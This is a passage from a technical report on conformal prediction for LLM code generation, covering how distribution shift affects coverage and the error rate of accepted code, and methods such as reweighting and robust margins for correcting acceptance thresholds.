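The generator, the score, the threshold and the error rate for each kind of problem are the same as before. The acceptance rate is still 50%, so an operator who monitors only that rate will not notice the change. The overall error rate passes the 5% limit long before the mix reaches half and half, when library problems make up about 10.7% of the total, or seven more per thousand than in calibration.

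The simple weighting works here because the threshold accepts half of the programs of each kind. When acceptance rates differ between kinds, the error rate under the new distribution has to be calculated as *Certify or Refuse* (2026) does, by dividing the probability that a program is both accepted and wrong by the probability that it is accepted, both under that distribution. If the threshold accepted only 20% of library programs, and 30% of those were still wrong, the error rate would be 3.2% in calibration and 10% after the shift. A score that withholds more of the difficult code therefore reduces the damage, but the error rate still triples in this example.

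### How much coverage a shift can cost

To limit the damage in general, one needs a measure of how far apart two distributions are. The total variation distance ρ is the largest difference between the probabilities that they assign to any one event. It equals half the sum of the absolute differences over all outcomes,

ρ = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|,

and ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that have no outcome in common. In the running example, ρ = ½(|0.9 − 0.5| + |0.1 − 0.5|) = 0.4.

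If the distributions behind the calibration set and the new problems differ by at most ρ, then coverage is at least

1 − α − ρ.

The distance must be measured between distributions of problems paired with their reference programs. The proof of the bound first holds the calibration set fixed, which also fixes the threshold. The probability that the prediction set contains the new problem's reference program then differs by at most ρ between the two distributions. This remains true after averaging over calibration sets, and coverage without the shift was at least 1 − α, so coverage with the shift is at least 1 − α − ρ. With α = 0.10 and ρ = 0.05, coverage is at least 85%.

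*Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (Correia and Louizos, 2025) derives the bound in much this way. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) applies it to cases where the choice of model changes the data. This could happen with code generation if users see that a system handles short exercises well and start giving it larger tasks.

The bound cannot be improved much without more information about the shift. Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues (2023) show that the coverage of a threshold can fall from β to max(0, β − ρ) in the worst case, in *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift*. An operator who knows ρ could set a stricter threshold in advance, an approach that Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020) developed in *Robust Validation*.

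The distance can be much smaller if the operator measures it on the scores of reference programs instead of on whole problems. Applying the same function to both distributions never increases the distance between them, and features that do not affect the score no longer contribute to that distance. If users switch from English to French and the scores stay the same, the distance between the requests is close to 1 but the distance between the scores is 0.

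*On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics with Applications to Bootstrap* (2026) obtains generally tighter bounds from the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is the largest difference between two cumulative distributions. This distance is enough because coverage depends only on how often scores fall on each side of a threshold. Suppose calibration scores are spread evenly over 0.00, 0.02, 0.04, ..., 0.98, and new scores over 0.01, 0.03, 0.05, ..., 0.99. The total variation distance is 1 because the two sets share no values, but the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is only 0.02.

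The operator still has to estimate the distance. Correia and Louizos consider it impractical to estimate total variation without knowing the two probability densities. They replace it with distances between score distributions, which the operator can estimate from samples, and mainly bound the loss of coverage averaged over all values of α. Their more direct bounds require correct answers for problems from the new distribution, which the operator can get only by testing.

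### Calibration problems collected over time

So far, we have assumed that all calibration problems come from one distribution. If a team collects them over a year, there may be no single distribution to compare the new problem with. Barber and colleagues handle this case by asking how much would change if the new problem swapped places with one of the calibration problems.

Let Z be the sequence of n calibration problems followed by the new one, and let Zⁱ be the same sequence with the new problem and the i-th calibration problem swapped. R(Z) and R(Zⁱ) are the corresponding lists of scores, and d is the total variation distance. For the usual rank threshold, their result is

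coverage ≥ 1 − α − (1/(n + 1)) Σ d(R(Z), R(Zⁱ)).

The proof replaces the step that failed with the fact that the new problem's probability of being strange exceeds the i-th calibration problem's by at most d(R(Z), R(Zⁱ)). Averaging these differences gives the bound, which holds however the problems depend on each other, and every distance is zero when the problems are exchangeable.

If the problems are independent and the i-th one differs from the new one by ρᵢ, the distance between the original and swapped sequences is at most 2ρᵢ − ρᵢ². The factor of two appears because a swap changes two places in the sequence. When all calibration problems come from one distribution at a distance of 0.05 from the new problem's distribution, this bound allows a loss of almost 0.0975, so the simpler bound of 0.05 is tighter.

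The swap bound is more useful when the calibration set is mixed. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 calibration problems predate a library release, and the other 700 come from the same distribution as the new problems. The loss of coverage is then at most 300/1,001, or about 30 percentage points, however different the old problems are. Under slow drift, suppose that each step back in the sequence adds at most 0.0001 to the distance from the new problem. The bound on the loss then works out at 0.0001 × n, which is 10 percentage points for 1,000 problems and 20 for 2,000. A team that collects problems for longer reduces its sampling error but weakens this bound. (Barber and colleagues also let recent problems count for more, which is a way of correcting the threshold.)

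The additive bound adds these losses to α, and they can be large relative to α when α is small. Barber and colleagues give a second bound for independent problems. If each calibration problem comes from the deployment distribution with probability 1 − c and from any other distribution with probability c, the miss rate is at most α/(1 − c). With α at 5% and c at 10%, this bound is 5.6%, whereas the additive bound could give 15%.

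The second bound is useless if deployment includes a kind of problem that calibration did not. Suppose 1% of new problems use a library that appears nowhere in the calibration set. Then no share of the calibration distribution matches the deployment distribution, so c is 1. But if nothing else changed, the total variation distance is only 0.01, and the additive bound allows a loss of one percentage point.

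### A larger loss for accepted code

Coverage is the probability of a single event, so it can change by at most ρ, and so can the joint probability that code is wrong and accepted. The error rate among accepted code is a ratio of two probabilities and can change by much more. The bound below follows in a few lines from the definition of total variation and is not taken from the papers above.

Fix a threshold with acceptance rate a and error rate ε on the calibration distribution. There are three possible outcomes for a problem:

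- The system accepts correct code, with probability a(1 − ε).
- The system accepts wrong code, with probability aε.
- The system withholds the code, with probability 1 − a.

After a shift of at most ρ, the probability of accepting wrong code is at most aε + ρ, and the probability of accepting correct code is at least a(1 − ε) − ρ. The error rate grows with the first and shrinks with the second, so it is at most

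(aε + ρ) / (aε + ρ + a(1 − ε) − ρ) = ε + ρ/a.

A shift reaches this limit by moving probability ρ from accepted correct code to accepted wrong code while the acceptance rate stays at a. The formula holds only when ρ is at most a(1 − ε), the total probability of accepted correct code. For larger shifts, the worst-case error rate is 100%.

If calibration gives a threshold whose true error rate is within the limit, the error rate after the shift is at most the limit plus ρ/a. A guarantee that holds with confidence 1 − δ before the shift therefore holds with the same confidence after it, but for this larger limit.

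Dividing by a makes a selective system more exposed to shift. In the experiments by Jeong and colleagues with GPT-4o, the acceptance rate was 0.337 at an error limit of 0.3. A shift of 0.05 could add 0.05/0.337, or 0.148, to the error rate. The measured rate of 0.224 would become 0.372, well above the limit, while a prediction set would lose at most 0.05 of its coverage under a shift of that size. For DeepSeek-R1, the same calculation gives the following:

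| Limit on the error rate | Acceptance rate | Measured error rate | Worst error rate after a shift of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.995 | 0.233 | 0.283 |
| 0.25 | 0.778 | 0.183 | 0.247 |
| 0.20 | 0.515 | 0.132 | 0.229 |
| 0.15 | 0.076 | 0.043 | 0.701 |

With a limit of 0.15, the system accepts so little code that, in the worst case, a shift of 0.05 could make most of it wrong. How far scores for code move between sets of problems has to be measured.

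The bound can be loose. In the running example, with ρ = 0.4 and a = 0.5, it allows an error rate of up to 4.8% + 80% = 84.8%, but the actual rate is 16%. In every 1,000 problems, 400 that used to be algorithmic are now library problems. The system withholds half of the programs for these 400 in either case, and the share of wrong programs among the other 200 rises from 2% to 30%, so only 56 programs change from accepted and correct to accepted and wrong.

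Measuring ρ on the three outcomes instead of on the problems gives 0.056, and the bound is then 4.8% + 0.056/0.5 = 16%, which is exact. But the operator can measure that distance only by testing the accepted code, and those tests would give the error rate directly.

Knowing the kind of shift also helps. *Certify or Refuse* assumes covariate shift and a cap on how much more common any problem can become. In the running example, library problems became five times as common, so the probability that code is both accepted and wrong is at most 5 × 2.4% = 12%. The operator can observe the new acceptance rate of 50% without running any tests. The error rate among accepted code is therefore at most 12%/50% = 24%, which is much closer to the actual 16%.

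### Thresholds that become too strict

A shift can also make the problems easier. If users of the running system stop asking for library code, the error rate among accepted programs falls from 4.8% to 2%, and the acceptance rate remains 50%. Suppose a lower threshold would accept 80% of the programs of each kind, with error rates of 4% for algorithmic code and 40% for library code. Its error rate on the calibration mix is 7.6%, so the operator was right to reject it, but on purely algorithmic problems its error rate is 4%, which is within the limit. The old threshold still keeps the error rate within the limit after the shift, but it withholds 30 programs per 100 problems that the system could have accepted, and people have to do that work instead.

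*Bayes with No Shame* (2026) contains a small simulation of this effect with numerical predictions. The quantity to predict varies more when an input x is large. The calibration data had x spread evenly between 0 and 1, while the test data had mostly small values. The intervals from this calibration data were ±2.51 and covered 94.6% of the test outcomes, although the target was 90%. Calibrating on data like the test data gave intervals of ±2.13 and coverage of 90.0%, so the original intervals were about 18% wider than necessary.

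Barber and colleagues also prove that, without ties, coverage is below 1 − α + 1/(n + 1) plus the same average of swap distances that limits the loss. They note that, without further assumptions, nobody can tell in advance whether a shift will cause too much coverage or too little. In their example, coverage falls if outcomes become more variable over time and rises if they become less variable. Both changes can have the same total variation distance, so an operator who knows only ρ does not know whether the threshold has become unsafe or wasteful.

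### Changes that do not appear in the problems

Concept shift can leave the problems, the programs and their scores unchanged. Suppose the library release described earlier, which renames functions, raises the error rate among accepted library programs from 30% to 80% on the original mix of 900 algorithmic and 100 library problems. Then 40 of the 50 accepted library programs are wrong instead of 15, and the overall error rate among accepted programs is 49/500, or 9.8%.

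The total variation distance between the old and new problems is zero, and so is the distance between the old and new scores of the generated programs. The distance between the old and new distributions of the three outcomes is 0.025, because 25 of every 1,000 problems moved from accepted and correct to accepted and wrong. The bound for accepted code gives 4.8% + 0.025/0.5 = 9.8%, which equals the new error rate. An ordinary library update can therefore produce the worst case in that derivation.

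Under concept shift, where the chance of an error on a given problem changes, no calculation from the problems alone can give a useful limit on the error rate. The requests, programs and scores can be the same whether a library still works or has broken every program that calls it. *Certify or Refuse* can use unlabeled problems from the new distribution only because it assumes that the chance of an error on a given problem has not changed.

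Correia and Louizos give a bound on the loss of coverage that needs no correct answers from the new distribution and does not assume a particular kind of shift. It applies to classification, where a model can score every possible label. The true label's score must lie between the lowest and highest of these scores, and the bound follows from that range. They warn that it can be quite loose when nothing more is known about the shift. For code, the possible answers include every program that could be written, so a system cannot score them all, and the range between the lowest and highest scores would probably be too wide to give a useful bound.

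## The case for keeping one threshold

The bounds in the previous section describe the most harm a shift of a given size can do, but actual shifts may do far less. If a program with a given score is as likely to be correct on new problems as it was on the calibration problems, the operator may be able to keep the old threshold without testing new problems. The case for expecting this is strongest when the scores come from running the programs.

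### Why a score from execution might keep its meaning

A score based on text probability depends on how many ways there are to write a solution. *Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in LLM Code Generation with Functional Clustering* (Ravuri and Amarasinghe, 2025) gives the example of a model that writes two programs with the same outputs, each with probability 30%. A text-based score gives each program 30%, but the model produces this behaviour 60% of the time. If new problems allow more ways to write the same solution, text-based scores fall even though the code is no worse, while the share of programs with identical outputs stays the same.

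Ravuri and Amarasinghe also explain why agreement should indicate correctness. They assume that each input has one correct output, so all correct programs behave alike, while random mistakes produce many different behaviours. This reasoning does not depend on what the task is about, and they propose a "universal threshold" on the share of programs in the largest cluster.

Some evidence suggests that execution-based scores are more stable across generators than scores based on token probabilities. *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* compares seven models on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming-contest problems with hidden tests. Uncertainty should correlate negatively with correctness. The correlation ranged from −0.43 to +0.27 when uncertainty was computed from token probabilities, so it had the wrong sign for some models. It ranged from −0.60 to −0.74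 when uncertainty was computed from the programs' outputs.

Running the code can also reveal some concept shifts. After the library release described earlier, a program that calls the old function name has the same text probability as before, but it crashes when run with the new version. The score must count crashes as failures to detect this, because programs that all crash in the same way would otherwise count as agreeing.

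Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation*, prove a result about disagreement that holds for every single task. Let I be the probability that two independently generated programs give different outputs on a random input, and let E be the probability that one program gives a wrong output. When two outputs differ, at least one of them is wrong, so

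I ≤ 2E.

If programs disagree 30% of the time, the error rate is at least 15%. This lower bound doesn't depend on a calibration set or exchangeability, so it still holds when the problems change.

But this is a lower bound on the error, and an operator who accepts code needs an upper bound. If the programs always agree, I is zero, and the inequality allows any error from 0 to 100%. Valentin and colleagues generated ten programs per task and ran them on 1,000 inputs. On tasks where Gemini 2.5 Pro's programs showed no disagreement, the average error was 20.7% on MBPP and 4.2% on HumanEval, so the same score came with about five times as much error on one benchmark as on the other. Ambiguous task descriptions or faulty reference solutions may explain part of the difference, but an operator's own calibration problems can have the same faults.

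A fixed threshold can accept more wrong programs when tasks get harder, even if each score still corresponds to the same error rate. Suppose a threshold accepts programs with at least 60% agreement, and 2% of those above 80% are wrong, compared with 10% of those between 60% and 80%. If three quarters of the accepted programs are above 80%, the overall error rate is 4%. If tasks get harder and only one quarter are above 80%, it rises to 8%. An operator can keep one threshold through such changes by setting it high enough that even the lowest accepted scores have an error rate within the limit.

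### A threshold moved from MBPP to HumanEval

Zhou and colleagues tested whether a threshold can be kept by calibrating CodeRefuser on MBPP and applying it to HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written Python problems. They kept the default settings of 64 programs and 64 generated tests per problem, α = 0.2, δ = 10% and k = 3. A problem therefore counted as too hard if its H@3, the chance that three random programs all fail, was above 0.2. To identify these problems, they generated 256 programs for each one and ran the benchmark's own tests on them.

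The table shows results for the version that filters the generated tests and scores a task by the size of its largest cluster. Precision is again the share of refused tasks that were too hard, and recall is the share of too-hard tasks that the system refused. The recall figures are approximate, as before.

| Model | Precision, calibrated on HumanEval | Precision, calibrated on MBPP | Recall, calibrated on HumanEval | Recall, calibrated on MBPP |
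|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder | 72.00% | 66.67% | 68% | 67% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 73.33% | 40.63% | 43% | 39% |
| CodeLlama | 91.67% | 91.51% | 92% | 91% |
| WizardCoder | 61.40% | 72.10% | 72% | 55% |

All four models date from before 2025, so the results are weak evidence about current generators, but this is still a direct test of a moved threshold. Zhou and colleagues conclude that there was "no significant decline in performance", but they report no significance test, and precision for Qwen2.5-Coder fell by almost 33 percentage points. With the three other versions of the score, precision for this model fell by 6 to 12 points. Average precision across the four models in the table fell from 74.6% to 67.7%.

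The comparison with perplexity is more favourable to keeping one threshold. For all four models, the execution-based score with a threshold from the other benchmark had higher precision on HumanEval than perplexity with a threshold calibrated on HumanEval itself. Perplexity's precision in that setting was 22% for Qwen2.5-Coder and 41% for WizardCoder.

The large drop for Qwen2.5-Coder depends on few tasks. The test within HumanEval used 40% of the benchmark, or about 66 tasks. About 18% of these were too hard for the model, judging by the precision of a baseline that refused nearly every task. The precision and recall in the table then imply only about seven refusals per run, so one task could change the precision by around ten points. Averaging over three runs reduces this noise but does not remove it.

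Precision also does not show whether the moved threshold was less safe. If the share of too-hard tasks was the same in both tests, the system refused about 10% of tasks for Qwen2.5-Coder with the HumanEval threshold and about 17% with the MBPP threshold, without catching more of the too-hard ones, so most of the damage was unnecessary refusals. WizardCoder's result is more worrying. Its precision rose by 11 points, but the share of too-hard tasks that got through also rose, from 28% to 45%.

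The two calibration sets also had very different sizes. Zhou and colleagues used 60% of each benchmark for calibration, which is about 98 tasks for HumanEval and almost 600 for MBPP. A larger calibration set allows a less cautious threshold, so some of the differences in the table may come from calibration set size rather than the change of benchmark.

### The risk after the move

The guarantee covers the average risk over all tasks, so this average is what to check after a shift. In an appendix, Zhou and colleagues plot the distribution of this risk over HumanEval tasks, using thresholds from MBPP. They describe the risk as "largely controlled below the target tolerance" but do not give the average.

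The average risk can exceed the tolerance even when a plot shows most tasks below it. Refused tasks always lie below the tolerance because their risk counts as zero, and a few admitted tasks with high risk can raise the average above it. For example, if 92% of tasks have a risk of 0 and the other 8% have a risk of 1, the average is 0.08, which exceeds a tolerance of 0.05.

The default tolerance of 0.2 was also easy for Qwen2.5-Coder to meet, because only about 18% of HumanEval tasks were too hard for it. If it reliably solved the rest, a system that refused nothing would have had an average risk of at most about 0.18. Staying within the tolerance would then not show whether the threshold was still valid after the problems changed.

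Moving a threshold from MBPP to HumanEval is also probably safer than the reverse. Across the 16 models that Valentin and colleagues tested, the average error on tasks without disagreement was 18.7% on MBPP and 4.7% on HumanEval. A threshold strict enough for MBPP should therefore often be stricter than necessary on HumanEval, which fits the extra refusals for Qwen2.5-Coder. A threshold moved from HumanEval to MBPP could accept too many incorrect solutions, but Zhou and colleagues do not report that test.

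Both benchmarks also consist of short, self-contained Python functions. Moving from one to the other is a much smaller change than in the running example, where the share of library-calling problems rose from 10% to 50%. Zhou and colleagues note that their method needs tasks with deterministic outputs and that they tested only Python.

### Agreement between different models

When all programs agree on a wrong answer, the cause is often a misread task description. Ravuri and Amarasinghe chose a threshold for a 2% error rate and found four HumanEval tasks on which wrong programs scored above it. In each case, the model had misunderstood part of the description, such as how to sum the digits of a negative number. After they added a clarifying sentence to each description, the model solved all four tasks with high agreement.

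This is a problem for a universal threshold, because the number of ambiguous requests can change. If new users describe their tasks less clearly, more programs may share the same misreading, and the same level of agreement will come with more errors. Ravuri and Amarasinghe also chose separate thresholds for HumanEval and LiveCodeBench. On LiveCodeBench, with programs from two models released in 2024, they saw no errors above 57% agreement, but only 33 problems were above that level. They chose this threshold after seeing the results. Even if they had fixed it in advance, no errors in 33 problems would give a binomial upper bound of 6.7% on the error rate at δ = 10%.

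They also noticed that different models tend to disagree on the misread tasks. *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* turns this observation into a score called ensemble semantic entropy. It groups programs from several models by their outputs, as CodeRefuser does for one model, and averages each group's probability over the models. If pₛ is the average probability of group s, the score is

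−Σ pₛ log pₛ,

where a low value means high agreement. It equals the average entropy of the individual models plus a term for how much the models differ. If one model always makes one mistake and another always makes a different one, each model has an entropy of 0, but the ensemble has an entropy of log 2, or about 0.69.

In a test on easy LiveCodeBench problems, GLM4-9B and Qwen3-8B each wrote six programs per problem. Among problems with at least three wrong programs, five or more programs shared the same wrong behaviour 31% of the time for GLM4-9B and 49% for Qwen3-8B. When the six programs were made up of three from each model, the rate was only 6%.

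The selective-generation experiment used twelve programs per problem, either all from one model or six from each of two models. If the entropy was below a threshold, the system accepted the problem and returned the longest program from the largest group. The table compares the two approaches at thresholds that accept 5% of wrong programs.

| Model and its partner | Correct programs accepted, one model | Correct programs accepted, two models | Error rate among accepted, one model | Error rate among accepted, two models |
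|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B with GLM4-9B | 39.6% | 72.5% | 9.2% | 5.2% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B with Qwen3-8B | 18.0% | 48.9% | 10.5% | 4.1% |
| gpt-oss-20B with Qwen3-Coder-30B | 40.5% | 60.4% | 1.6% | 1.1% |

The error rates among accepted code are this report's calculations from the paper's accuracy figures. The paper attributes those figures to thresholds that accept 10% of wrong programs, but the figures are consistent only with thresholds that accept 5%. They imply that 56%, 70% and 89% of the selected programs were correct in the three rows. The 53.4% improvement in the abstract is relative; the largest gain in accuracy was from 40.9% to 62.6%.

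These results show that a second model makes agreement more informative, but they don't show that a threshold stays valid when the problems change. The thresholds came from LiveCodeBench results and were evaluated only on that benchmark. Even if a threshold still accepted the same shares of correct and wrong programs on new problems, the error rate among accepted programs could change. For Qwen3-Coder-30B and its partner, that error rate would rise from 4.1% to 13.3% if the share of generated programs that are correct fell from 70% to 40%.

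The same paper also uses agreement to decide when a pair of smaller models should pass a problem to a larger one. The score for this decision rises with the share of programs that pass the public tests, falls with the entropy, and cannot exceed 0.5. With a threshold of 0.2, the system accepted 81% of problems from the smaller models, and 18% of the accepted programs failed the hidden tests. With a threshold of 0.3, it accepted 70%, and 8% failed. If scores on new problems were 0.1 higher for code of the same quality, keeping the threshold at 0.3 could more than double the error rate. Even at 0.5, which required every program to pass the public tests and agree with the others, 5.3% of accepted programs failed, so no threshold on this score would have brought the measured error rate below 5%.

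## The case for correcting the threshold before deployment

An operator who can foresee how the problems will change can correct the threshold in advance, without assuming that scores will mean the same thing on the new problems. For example, a team that knows half of next quarter's requests will call external libraries can reweight the calibration problems to resemble the expected ones, add a safety margin that covers any change up to a stated size, or set a separate threshold for each kind of problem.

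### Reweighting the calibration problems

*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) corrects for covariate shift, where only the mix of problems changes. It weights each problem by its probability in deployment divided by its probability in calibration. In the running example, library problems go from 10% to 50% of the mix, so each gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5. Algorithmic problems go from 90% to 50%, so each gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.556.

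The rank rule then counts weight instead of problems. Let the calibration problems have weights w₁, …, wₙ and the new problem weight w. The operator sorts the reference programs' scores from highest to lowest and adds up their weights until the total reaches

(1 − α)(w₁ + … + wₙ + w).

The score at that point is the threshold. If every weight is 1, this is the ordinary rule. The new problem's weight is included in the total but not in the running sum, because its reference program's score is unknown.

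In the earlier example with nine calibration problems and α = 20%, the threshold was 0.52. Suppose the two lowest scores, 0.52 and 0.31, belong to library problems, and each of these has three times the weight of each of the other seven. For a new algorithmic problem, the total weight is 7 + 6 + 1 = 14, and the weights, added from the highest score down, have to reach 80% of that, or 11.2. The sum is 10 at the score 0.52 and 13 at 0.31, so the threshold drops to 0.31. If library problems have five times the weight and the new problem is also a library problem, the sum has to reach 17.6, but the nine calibration problems add up to only 17, so the prediction set must contain every possible program.

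To see why the rule works, suppose we have all n + 1 problems but don't know which one is new. Under exchangeability, each is equally likely to be the new one, but under covariate shift, a problem with five times the weight of another is five times as likely to be the new one. The new reference score therefore has probability at least 1 − α of lying in the part of the list that holds a share 1 − α of the weight.

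The same weights can predict the error rate among accepted code. In the running example they give:

| Kind of problem | Weight | Accepted | Accepted and wrong | Weighted accepted | Weighted wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | 0.556 | 450 | 9 | 250 | 5 |
| Library-calling | 5 | 50 | 15 | 250 | 75 |
| All | | 500 | 24 | 500 | 80 |

The weighted error rate is 80/500, or 16%, which estimates the system's error rate after the shift. The operator can calculate this without testing any new problems, and can then look for a higher threshold. But 75 of the 80 weighted errors come from only 15 programs. If 12 library programs had happened to be wrong instead of 15, the estimate would have been 13%.

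### The loss of effective sample size

A common measure of this extra uncertainty is the effective sample size,

(Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ².

In the running example, the weights sum to 1,000 and their squares sum to about 2,778, so the effective sample size is 1,000²/2,778, or about 360. The 1,000 tested problems give about as much information on the new mix as 360 problems drawn from it would. At a target of 90%, true coverage would typically fall between about 87% and 93%, compared with 88% to 92% without weights. Tibshirani and colleagues checked this measure by running the unweighted method on a calibration set reduced to the effective sample size, and its coverage varied by almost the same amount as the weighted method's.

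Their theorem guarantees coverage only on average over calibration draws. *PAC Prediction Sets Under Covariate Shift* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2021) provides a stronger guarantee, which holds with probability 1 − δ over the draw. It uses rejection sampling, which keeps each calibration problem with a probability equal to its weight divided by the largest weight, b. The remaining problems are independent draws from the new distribution, so the usual binomial bound applies to them.

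On average, n/b problems remain. In the running example b is 5, so all 100 library problems stay and each algorithmic problem stays with probability 1/9, leaving about 200 of the 1,000. Park and colleagues prove their result for coverage, but a test of the error rate among accepted code works on the same 200 problems. To show that a threshold meets a 5% limit with δ at 10%, the operator needs at least 45 accepted programs with no errors, or 77 with one error. The old threshold would accept programs for about 100 of the 200 problems, and about 16 of those programs would be wrong.

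Discarding four fifths of the tested problems is unnecessary. Pournaderi (2026), in *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift*, shows that the uncertainty of a weighted threshold depends on the chi-squared divergence and on the average weight among the share α of new problems with the largest weights, not on the largest weight alone. The chi-squared divergence is the average squared difference between the weights and 1 over the calibration distribution. It is 1.78 in the running example, which again gives an effective sample size of 1,000/(1 + 1.78) ≈ 360. The weighted rule at a somewhat stricter level provides the 1 − δ guarantee without discarding any problems.

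### Estimating the weights from untested problems

So far, the operator has known the new mix. Otherwise, the weights have to come from a sample of new problems, which do not need test results. Tibshirani and colleagues label the calibration problems 0 and the new ones 1, and train a classifier to tell them apart. If the classifier gives a problem a probability p of being new, its estimated weight is

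p / (1 − p).

Suppose the operator has 1,000 untested new problems, half of which call a library. The combined data then contain 600 library problems, 500 of them new, so p is 5/6 and the weight is 5. Of the 1,400 algorithmic problems, 500 are new, so their weight is 500/900, or 0.556. If the two samples differed in size, all the weights would change by the same factor, which cancels in the threshold rule.

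Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of aircraft wing noise, with a coverage target of 90%. After they shifted the distribution of the inputs, the ordinary method covered 82.2% of outcomes. Coverage was 90.8% with the true weights and 91.0% with estimated ones. This is an easy case for a classifier, because the data have only five input features and one of the two classifiers could represent the chosen shift exactly.

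Park and colleagues tried a harder case with images of 345 kinds of object in six styles. They calibrated on 50,000 images from all six styles, then tested on one style at a time. The limit on the miss rate was 10%. The table shows average miss rates over 100 trials, with the average number of labels in a prediction set in brackets.

| New images | No correction | Estimated weights | Intervals around the weights |
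|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches | 14.2% (13) | 11.6% (19) | 7.8% (40) |
| Paintings | 15.9% (15) | 11.3% (30) | 7.6% (53) |
| Infographics | 36.3% (36) | 11.4% (165) | 7.8% (216) |
| Quick drawings | 6.9% (6) | 9.7% (4) | 6.7% (6) |

Estimated weights removed most of the excess errors, but the average miss rate stayed above 10% for three of these four styles. The theorem guarantees an average miss rate of at most 10% with the true weights, so errors in the estimated weights probably caused the remaining excess. For quick drawings, which were easier than the calibration mix, the weights made the sets smaller.

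The last column uses Park and colleagues' full method, which puts an interval around each weight. It then assumes the worst case within these intervals, giving calibration examples that the set misses their highest weight and all others their lowest. This kept the miss rate within the limit in all nine of the paper's settings, but the sets for infographics contained almost two thirds of all labels. *Prediction Sets Adaptive to Unknown Covariate Shift* (2022) also starts from rejection sampling but adds a statistical correction for the error in the estimated weights.

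Using intervals for the weights can also raise the estimated error rate of accepted code. Suppose the operator has only 100 untested new problems and 50 of them call a library. A 95% interval for the library share is about 40% to 60%, so a library problem has a weight between 4 and 6, and an algorithmic problem has a weight between 0.44 and 0.67. Giving wrong programs the highest weights and correct ones the lowest raises the estimated error rate from 16% to about 22%. More untested problems would narrow the intervals, and they are easy to collect.

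### Choosing what the weights depend on

Programming requests are long texts, so a classifier can find many differences between old and new requests that don't affect whether the code is correct. In the earlier example of users who switch from English to French, a classifier given the wording would separate the two groups almost perfectly. The weights would then become extreme, and the effective sample size would drop sharply.

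Tibshirani and colleagues suggest computing the weights from only the feature that drives the change, when the operator knows which one it is. In one of their examples, a hospital can compute the weights from just the share of another hospital's patients who have a certain trait. For generated code, the share of library problems would be enough if the problems within each kind stay the same. If new library requests also use less common libraries than before, these weights won't correct for that part of the change.

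### Problems that calibration never contained

Reweighting can only give more importance to problems already in the calibration set. Tibshirani and colleagues therefore assume that every kind of problem in deployment had some chance of appearing in calibration. If the calibration set contains only Python problems and a tenth of new requests are for Rust, the weight of a Rust problem is 0.1/0, which is infinite. The coverage rule then returns every possible program. With rejection sampling, b is infinite and no calibration problems remain.

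With estimated weights, this failure may go unnoticed. One classifier that Tibshirani and colleagues used sometimes gave a problem a probability of exactly 1 of being new, so they capped the probability at 0.99, which caps the weight at 99. Suppose 2,000 Python calibration problems have a weight of 0.9 each, and a new Rust problem has the capped weight. At α = 10%, the rule returns an ordinary threshold, with about 95% of the Python reference scores at or above it. The calculation uses no Rust results, so an operator has to look for such problems separately and withhold their code until tests are available.

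### Weights for label shift

Under label shift, the weights depend on whether the program is correct instead of on the problem. Angelopoulos and colleagues handle both kinds of shift with versions of the same weighted method. Accepted code is either correct or incorrect, so the operator needs only two weights.

The operator can estimate them from the acceptance rate. Suppose 80% of calibration programs are correct, and the threshold accepts 60% of correct programs and 10% of wrong ones. It accepts 50% of all programs, and 4% of those are wrong. In deployment the acceptance rate falls to 35%. If π is the new share of correct programs, then

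0.6π + 0.1(1 − π) = 0.35,

so π is 50%. Correct programs get a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and wrong ones 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, and the error rate among accepted code is now 5%/35%, or about 14%. *PAC Prediction Sets Under Label Shift* (2023) puts intervals around such weights and then uses rejection sampling as Park and colleagues do. In this example, about 400 of 1,000 calibration problems would remain.

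But the same drop in the acceptance rate can have another cause. Suppose 80% of programs are still correct, but the generator's confidence scores are lower, so the threshold accepts only 41% of the correct ones. The acceptance rate is again about 35%, but the error rate is less than 6%. The calculation would still give 14%, and the operator would raise the threshold too far. Missing a real shift is more dangerous. If a library release breaks accepted programs without changing their scores, the acceptance rate stays the same and the calculation doesn't detect the change.

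### Margins for the worst case

Weights require an estimate of how the mix of problems will change, while the method in *Robust Validation* requires only a limit on the size of the change. The operator sets this limit as a distance from the calibration distribution, and the threshold must keep its coverage under every distribution within that distance.

Correcting the threshold is fairly simple because the worst-case coverage for a given distance depends only on the coverage before the shift. The operator finds the stricter coverage level that the worst-case shift would reduce to the target, then applies the ordinary rank rule at that level. For total variation distance, coverage can fall by at most ρ, so the stricter level is 1 − α + ρ, which follows from the formula in *When Environments Shift* (2026). With 1,000 calibration problems, α = 10% and ρ = 5%, the operator calibrates at 95%,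 and the threshold moves from the 901st-highest score to the 951st-highest.

With the chi-squared divergence D defined above, coverage of β can fall to

β − √(Dβ(1 − β)),

or to zero if this is negative. For D = 0.02 and a target of 90%, the operator has to calibrate at about 93.5%. (*Robust Validation* writes 2ρ in place of D, which is right if its divergence ρ includes a factor of one half. Next to the formula the paper prints the definition without that factor.)

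The required level depends heavily on the choice of distance. For the shift in the running example, the total variation distance is 0.4, and 0.9 + 0.4 is more than 1, so only a set of all programs would be safe. The chi-squared divergence of the same shift is 1.78, which gives a level of 99.5%. If the operator knows that no problem becomes more than five times as common, a miss rate of 2% in calibration can grow to at most 10%, so a level of 98% is enough. Park and colleagues used this rule as a baseline, dividing the tolerated miss rate by the largest weight. It kept the miss rate within the limit, but for two of the six image styles its sets contained all 345 labels.

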